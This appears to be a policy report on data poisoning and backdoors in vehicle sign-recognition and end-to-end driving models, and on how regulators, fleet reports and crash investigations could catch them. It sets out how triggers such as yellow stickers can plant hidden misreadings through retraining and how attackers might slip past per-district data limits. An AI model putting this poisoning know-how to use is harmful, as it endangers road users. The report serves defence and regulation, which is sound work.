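*Double-Cross Attacks* (Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher, 2021) demonstrated an attack on this kind of selection. The researchers designed images containing a trigger so that the victim's system would choose them for labelling. The images also misled human annotators, who gave them the attacker's label. After retraining, the model gave that label to other images with the trigger, while its other answers were unaffected. The experiments included human annotators on Amazon SageMaker, a commercial machine-learning platform, but did not involve cars photographing altered signs. An attacker who relied on cars to photograph such signs would have less control over how the images looked.

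Some developers use federated learning, in which pictures stay on the devices that took them. Each device trains a copy of the model and sends back only its changes to the weights, which the developer combines. This is good for privacy, but nobody can inspect the pictures. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that an attacker who took part in a single round could plant a backdoor that made an image classifier label cars with a particular feature as birds. The attacker sent a manipulated model, which requires much more access than putting a sticker on a sign.

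A backdoor for cars in front of a striped wall lasted longer than one for green cars. The researchers suggested that green cars were closer to the honest participants' data, so later updates were more likely to overwrite the planted behaviour. If the same holds for road signs, a rare trigger helps an attacker both because tests are unlikely to include it and because later fleet data is unlikely to correct the behaviour it causes.

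### Positions in the UN discussions

In June 2024, WP.29 adopted a short, non-binding text on AI in vehicles. As GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises it, updates from AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The working party on automated vehicles had downgraded the text from a draft resolution to a guidance document because the work was not mature enough. Canada and the European Commission doubted that WP.29 needed to endorse it.

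The best argument for this position is that it lets an authority spend its limited time on updates that change something important. A supplier that corrects the reading of one rare sign shouldn't have to repeat a whole approval. But the result depends on how "significantly" is defined, and a backdoor may leave every measured function unchanged. Small losses can also add up. If an authority sets the threshold at one percentage point per update, a recogniser that loses 0.4 points a month never crosses it, yet it is 4.8 points worse after a year. Comparing each version with the approved one, rather than with its predecessor, would show the loss crossing the threshold in the third month.

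A drafting text from late 2026 is stricter. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it states that regulated safety systems do not learn incrementally in the field, and that retraining produces a new version. The manufacturer must then repeat validation and verification, have the new version reassessed, and deliver it as a controlled update under Regulation 156. This position follows from how training works, since retraining on partly new data produces new weights, and the old tests were run on a different model.

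Reassessment delays corrections. If a country introduces a new sign and the recogniser misreads it, cars will keep getting the speed limit wrong until the reassessment is finished. Suppliers might respond by saving up corrections for one large update a year. The summary doesn't specify who carries out the reassessment. If the manufacturer can do it alone, the requirement may differ little in practice from the current rules.

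In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach, an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the system would cover the data lifecycle, model development, verification, change control and monitoring in operation. Authorities would regulate these processes instead of setting technical requirements for each product, and would not need to re-approve model updates.

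There is a strong case for auditing the training process to guard against poisoning, because that process is what an attacker tampers with. An auditor who examines how photographs enter the training set may find a weakness that extensive track testing would miss. One audit could also cover all twelve monthly updates and every model the manufacturer trains. *The future of homologation*, by the Dutch approval authority RDW, takes a similar view, describing a shift "from static approval to continuous lifecycle compliance".

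Even a good process can produce a bad model. An insider with the right permissions, or an attacker using yellow stickers, may poison the training data without breaking any rule that an auditor would check. If nobody outside the company examines the updated versions, the authority has to trust that the process worked each time. The Dutch proposal would be more convincing if it let the authority call in any version, with its data, for an unannounced assessment.

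At present, one authority can audit and certify a manufacturer's update processes while another approves its vehicles. In May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed that the same authority should do both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an April paper had warned of "huge consequences" for manufacturers that use several authorities. There is a good case for a single authority for retrained models, because the people who review the decision not to report an update should know what the original tests covered.

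The UN's AI group has not settled how to handle retraining after approval. In its April 2026 draft, the group noted that current rules may need evaluation to address the testing and updating of AI, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The United Kingdom separately proposed listing poor management of changes to AI as a risk.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act offers a possible compromise between reassessing every version and reassessing none. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in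 the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one.

These provisions of the AI Act do not apply directly to vehicles. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but this obligation does not cover the Act's assessment procedures, so the Commission would have to choose to adopt the idea.

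A plan for the sign recogniser might allow monthly retraining with the same architecture, using data from named sources, as long as accuracy stays above a set level in every kind of weather. The supplier would then know in advance which updates are allowed, and the authority could consider the risks before the first one. But the authority would be approving a procedure for data that does not exist yet. Performance limits alone would let poisoned data through, so the plan should also limit where the data can come from and how much any one source or place can contribute.

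### A year of monthly retraining

Suppose the authority approves the recogniser in December, and the supplier retrains it every month of the following year. Each time, the supplier starts from the previous month's weights and adds 5,000 fleet photographs to the original 160,000. In May, an attacker scratches the numerals on ten real "80" signs in one district and puts a yellow square on each. The damaged signs are hard to read, so the cars send back 50 photographs of them. The labellers work out the correct limit from other frames and enter "80".

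By then the training set contains 185,000 photographs, so the 50 make up 0.03% of it. This is far below the shares in the published experiments on perception models, and the attack might well fail. This example assumes that it works and that the recogniser now reads "30" signs with a yellow square as "80". Its accuracy on ordinary signs has risen from 99.2% to 99.3%.

The table shows what each position would require, and where somebody could catch the poison.

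| Position | What the twelve updates require | Where somebody could catch the May poison |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 156, on the looser reading | Twelve assessments by the manufacturer, with records; no application if it finds no effect on an approval | The supplier's own checks, or a later review if the authority picks May and looks at the data |
| WP.29's 2024 considerations | Renewed certification only after a significant change to a certified function | Probably nowhere outside the company, because measured performance has improved |
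| Late-2026 drafting text | Twelve rounds of validation, verification and reassessment | The May reassessment, if it covers the new photographs or compares the April and May models on signs with stickers |
| Dutch proposal | Audits of the manufacturer's processes, with no re-approval of each version | The supplier's data checks, if the auditors made sure that these look for repeated objects and clusters of places |
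| Pre-determined change plan | No new assessment while the updates stay within the plan | A limit in the plan on how much new data can come from one place |

All the labels in May are correct, so checking them would not reveal the attack. The clue is the same yellow square in 50 photographs, all of "80" signs in one district. A plan that let no district supply more than 0.5% of a month's photographs would stop the update, because this district supplied 1%. The attacker could avoid that limit by spreading the signs over several districts, but this would require more travel and increase the risk of being seen.

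An assessor who spent ten seconds on each photograph would need about 14 hours to look at all 5,000 new ones, compared with more than 500 hours for the full training set. This shorter review is an advantage of monthly retraining, provided the supplier can prove which photographs are new. The same data fingerprints that an auditor would use for the original training set can provide that proof.

A speed-sign recogniser needs some reassessment after approval, but twelve full reassessments a year would be hard to justify. As a reasonable compromise, the manufacturer could notify the authority of every version and supply its checksum, a list of the new data sources and a comparison with the approved model. The authority would then reassess the model every three months and examine all the data added since the last reassessment. In June, it would examine the photographs from April, May and June,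 which would take about 42 hours. By then, the version poisoned in May might have been on the road for a month, and poison added in April could have been there for two. For a system that drives the car without supervision, the authority should insist on reassessment before each release.

If nobody notices the squares until early September, they will have affected four updates, from May to August. The supplier should delete the 50 photographs, return to the April weights and retrain with the remaining data, because the backdoor may survive if training continues from the August weights. If the supplier used the poisoned recogniser to label any photographs from June onwards, it also has to check those labels.

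The register that Regulation 156 requires would help the manufacturer find the cars with the affected versions. The regulation also requires that a car can restore its previous software, or enter a safe state, when an update fails or is interrupted. This provision would not apply to the May update, which installed correctly, so the manufacturer would have to send out the April weights as a new update. It could do so quickly only if it had kept them.

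## Evidence from approved vehicles in use

European authorities have approved cars in which a single learned model does most of the driving, and the manufacturer has updated those cars since. So far the approvals cover only driver-assistance systems, which a person must supervise, but they are the best public evidence of what an authority asks about such a model in practice.

### Exemptions for end-to-end systems

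In an end-to-end system, one large model turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation from the Dutch approval authority RDW, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) give two reasons why such a system may not fully meet UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance. A manufacturer cannot always hold the model to the regulation's specific limits, and the model may behave less repeatably than traditional tests require.

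The manufacturer can instead apply for exemptions under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 for new technologies that are incompatible with existing rules. It must explain the incompatibility and present test results proving that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies with those rules. The approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it. Other member states can accept it on their own territory while they wait for an EU-wide vote.

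RDW first works out which exemptions the system needs. It then assesses the manufacturer's data, studies and test reports, and checks them by verifying the simulation tools and testing the car on a track and on public roads. It also audits safety management across the manufacturer's organisation and reviews the safety concept. After approval, the manufacturer reports on cars in use, and each software update requires an assessment of its effect on the exemptions.

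Gouweleeuw and Mostert do not mention training data. The audit of the organisation could cover it, but only if the auditors chose to examine it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues recommended in 2024 that auditors check any production model for backdoors, using several detection methods because none is reliable alone. The published list of steps does not include this check.

### What RDW says it checked

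On 10 April 2026, RDW used Article 39 to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now sold in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June after questions in the Dutch parliament, describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. It assessed whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its own experts reviewed the statistics.

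All of this concerns data about how the cars drove. RDW does not say whether it examined the model's training recordings or checked who labelled them and who could change them. It may have done more than it has described, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information that it cannot always publish. A month earlier, Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quoted RDW's general manager as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively."

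Tesla's *Article 39*, an online summary of the company's evidence, shows sample training clips and describes the training set as an extensive collection of driving scenarios. The evidence is mostly collision statistics and road tests. In six European cities, Tesla counted more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and roundabouts, without a safety-critical event. If these were independent tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 77,000. But the routes were fixed, so many of the encounters must have been repeat visits to the same junctions, and the real bound is weaker.

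One of Tesla's studies shows how a misread sign could go undetected in this kind of evidence. Tesla asked for an exemption that lets the car exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. To support the request, the company examined 708 European driving samples in which the car had exceeded the detected limit. A car that misread "30" as "80" and drove at 75 would not have exceeded the limit it detected, so it could not have been among these samples. The study was reasonable for its purpose, but an authority looking for misread signs would have to compare the car's speed with the limit on the sign.

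Outsiders have not pressed for information about training data either. Six days after the approval, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, sent RDW nine questions. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) covers subjects including driver monitoring, night driving and overreliance, but not the data that trained the model. The people who prepare such data can be reached, however. Reuters journalists interviewed nine data labellers for an investigation of Tesla's safety claims, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. An auditor could ask labellers what instructions they received and whether they could edit the images.

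### Acceptance by other states and later updates

UA.News' *Italy preliminarily approves Tesla driver assistance system* lists eleven other countries that had accepted the Dutch approval by 20 November: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the EU-wide vote. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

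Eleven acceptances add less evidence than eleven full assessments would. Belgium, for example, had access to all of RDW's test data and ran only a shortened test phase, according to electrive's *Tesla secures first European approval for ‘FSD (Supervised)’ driver assistance system* (2026). This avoids duplicate testing, but a gap in the Dutch assessment is likely to carry over to every country that relies on it.

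Besides Tesla's system, RDW lists Ford's BlueCruise as approved in this way. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. *Rattlöst i Rom*, in Dagens PS, reports that in November Germany approved a Mercedes system that assists the driver from start to destination, but it does not give the legal route.

RDW has since assessed two updates to the Tesla system. On 3 November it approved a change that reduced how far drivers can let the car exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW considered the changes minor, checked how the car behaved with them and kept the approval valid on the same terms. Two weeks later RDW approved stricter driver monitoring after testing the update on its track and on public roads, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. An authority can therefore examine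 a new version before customers receive it, but testers could look for these changes directly. If Tesla retrained the driving model, RDW would have no list of altered functions to check.

The service record is good but short. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without a "relevant" incident, a term RDW does not define. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about one such incident per eight million kilometres. In late November RDW still had not needed to intervene over an incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). RDW now requires monthly instead of yearly reports, which should reveal common faults sooner. But if nobody placed a trigger beside those roads, a backdoor would not have affected the record. Supervision can also hide errors, because a driver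 who brakes in time may prevent a reportable incident.

### Japan's proposal

According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's October 2026 proposal to review the UN rules for end-to-end systems has three steps: identify the problems, decide whether such systems need their own requirements, and then consider amendments. The second step could cover training data, though the summary does not list it among the concerns.

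Japan also sees end-to-end systems' lower dependence on detailed maps as an advantage. It makes them cheaper to deploy, but it may remove the check against a map, which is one of the better safeguards against a misread sign. A manufacturer could keep a simple map of speed limits for that check even if the driving model does not use it.

### Emissions defeat devices

Authorities have already dealt with approved cars that behaved differently under test than on the road. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted portable emissions instruments to three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit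 on the road.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a software recall that did not solve them. US emissions rules, unlike US safety rules, require a federal certificate, and regulators refused to certify the next year's diesels unless Volkswagen gave an adequate explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

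The European Union responded by adding road tests with portable instruments, starting with new types in September 2017. At first it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Manufacturers also had to disclose any strategy that changes how the emission controls work. The 2018 type-approval regulation then required a minimum number of market surveillance tests and let the European Commission test cars itself and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.

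Road tests worked because a defeat device is roughly a backdoor in reverse. Its trigger is the laboratory test, and the car emits too much everywhere else, so almost any ordinary drive with the right instrument exposes it. A poisoned sign recogniser fails only when its trigger is present, so if the same engineers had driven a car with one from Los Angeles to Seattle, they would probably have recorded a long series of correct readings.

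Unlike a neural network, Volkswagen's software also contained explicit instructions that researchers could find in the code. Those who later analysed it found a routine that compared the distance driven over time with the pattern of the official test.

The more important difference is that people at Volkswagen knew about the hidden behaviour. Investigators could question them and read their emails, and the prospect of fines may deter other companies from doing the same. A manufacturer whose data someone else has poisoned may sincerely declare that its car has no hidden behaviour. Fines could still make it more careful about its suppliers, but they cannot make it disclose what it does not know. The duty to disclose would be more useful if it covered facts the manufacturer can find out, such as its data sources, labelling companies and pretrained models.

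### The incident record

The survey by Fernández Llorca and colleagues and NIST's 2025 account of real incidents include no case of poisoning in a vehicle, but neither covers 2026, when end-to-end driver assistance reached customers in Europe.

The absence of known cases is some evidence that attacks are rare, because a crude attack would probably have been noticed. A backdoor is easier to miss because it causes no errors until somebody triggers it, and the resulting errors may look like ordinary mistakes.

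Fernández Llorca and colleagues list real failures of vehicle vision systems, including a Tesla that hit a lorry, and note that people generally assume the causes are benign. That is very likely correct, since ordinary failures are common, but it remains an assumption until somebody examines the model and its data. According to ETSC's letter, the US regulator is investigating whether Tesla's system ignores red traffic lights. Nothing in the letter points to tampering, but a planted fault could produce the same complaints.

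A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose ten poisoned models are in use. In a given year, each has a 20% chance that somebody triggers it, a 50% chance that this leads to an investigated crash, and a 5% chance that the investigators recognise the poisoning. The chance of a confirmed case from any one model is 0.5%, and the chance of none from all ten is

(1 − 0.005)¹⁰ ≈ 95%

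If someone thinks it equally likely that there are ten poisoned models or none, a year without a confirmed case should lower their probability of ten only from 50% to about 49%. If investigators recognised poisoning 80% of the time, a year without a case would lower it to about 30%. Better investigations would therefore make the absence of confirmed cases stronger evidence against poisoning.

### What reports from the fleet should contain

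UN Regulation 185 will require manufacturers to monitor and report on automated vehicles in service, but a fleet-wide error rate would hide a backdoor. Suppose a fleet reads 20 million signs a month and misreads 0.1% of them, or 20,000. An attacker then triggers the backdoor by putting a yellow sticker on the "30" sign outside one school. Of the thousand cars that pass the sign that month, 900 read it as "80", when normally only one would misread it. The error rate at that sign rises from 0.1% to 90%, but the fleet's rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.1045%, which nobody would notice.

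Monthly reports should therefore break errors down by place and model version. The manufacturer can check 20 million readings without human labelling by comparing each one with the map and with other cars' readings of the same sign. If readings suddenly disagree at a sign that earlier cars read correctly, the manufacturer should look at the pictures, though the road authority may only have changed the limit. This method fails if the attacker removes the sticker after one car has passed, or if all the passing cars send their readings too late for anyone to inspect the sign.

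### Investigating a suspected poisoning

Suppose a car drives past a school at 80 km/h and hits a child. New cars in the European Union must carry an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and other values for about five seconds before a crash, but no camera images. These data can show that the car was speeding, but not why.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a separate recorder for events such as activation of the system and requests for the driver to take over. Investigators must be able to identify the software version or RXSWIN (the software identification number) in use at each event. An RXSWIN does not identify the perception model's weights, so the record should also include their checksum. The manufacturer would also have to keep a copy of every version it has released so that investigators could examine the model that the checksum identifies.

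Investigators need the images as the recogniser received them, because compression may remove a faint trigger. This need not take much storage. A crop of 200 by 200 pixels is about 120 kilobytes, so 60 pictures of one sign take up 7 megabytes, and a car that passes 200 signs a day would store 1.4 gigabytes a day. The car could overwrite the images after a week unless there had been a crash. For an end-to-end system, the recorder would have to keep the full input from every camera for a shorter period, along with the model's commands.

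With these records, investigators could run the stored images through the same weights. If the model outputs "80" again, the fault is probably in the model. They could then edit the sticker out of the images, try it on other signs and search the training data for it. The table shows the likely results.

| Check | Ordinary error | Evasion attack | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sticker from the stored images | Usually still wrong | Correct | Correct |
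| Put the sticker on many other signs | Little effect | Works on some | Often works on most |
| Search the training data for the sticker | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant | Found, unless well disguised |
| Retrain without the suspicious images | Little change | May still work | Effect disappears or weakens |

The first two checks cannot reliably separate an evasion attack from a backdoor, so investigators also need the supplier's data. If they find 800 photographs of signs with the same yellow square, all labelled "80", and the effect disappears when the supplier retrains from scratch without them, they have strong evidence of poisoning. They could then use the signed change log to find the account that added the photographs.

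Few crash investigations could go this far now. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, police often finish their work once they have recorded the scene, interviews and traffic offences. Reading the vehicle's data can require specialised software and the manufacturer's help. Investigators may also lack training in automated systems and struggle to obtain proprietary information. A manufacturer that suspects it is a victim of data poisoning has a reason to help, but it may also fear a recall and claims for damages.

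Independent investigators should therefore have a right to the weights and training records, under confidentiality if necessary. ETSC has called for independent investigation of crashes involving assisted driving and publication of the findings. Publication would matter particularly for poisoning, because other manufacturers may have bought data from the same labelling company. Investigators need not identify the attacker first. They look for a probable cause, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction, and a finding that poisoning was the probable cause would be enough for an authority to order the affected version off the road.
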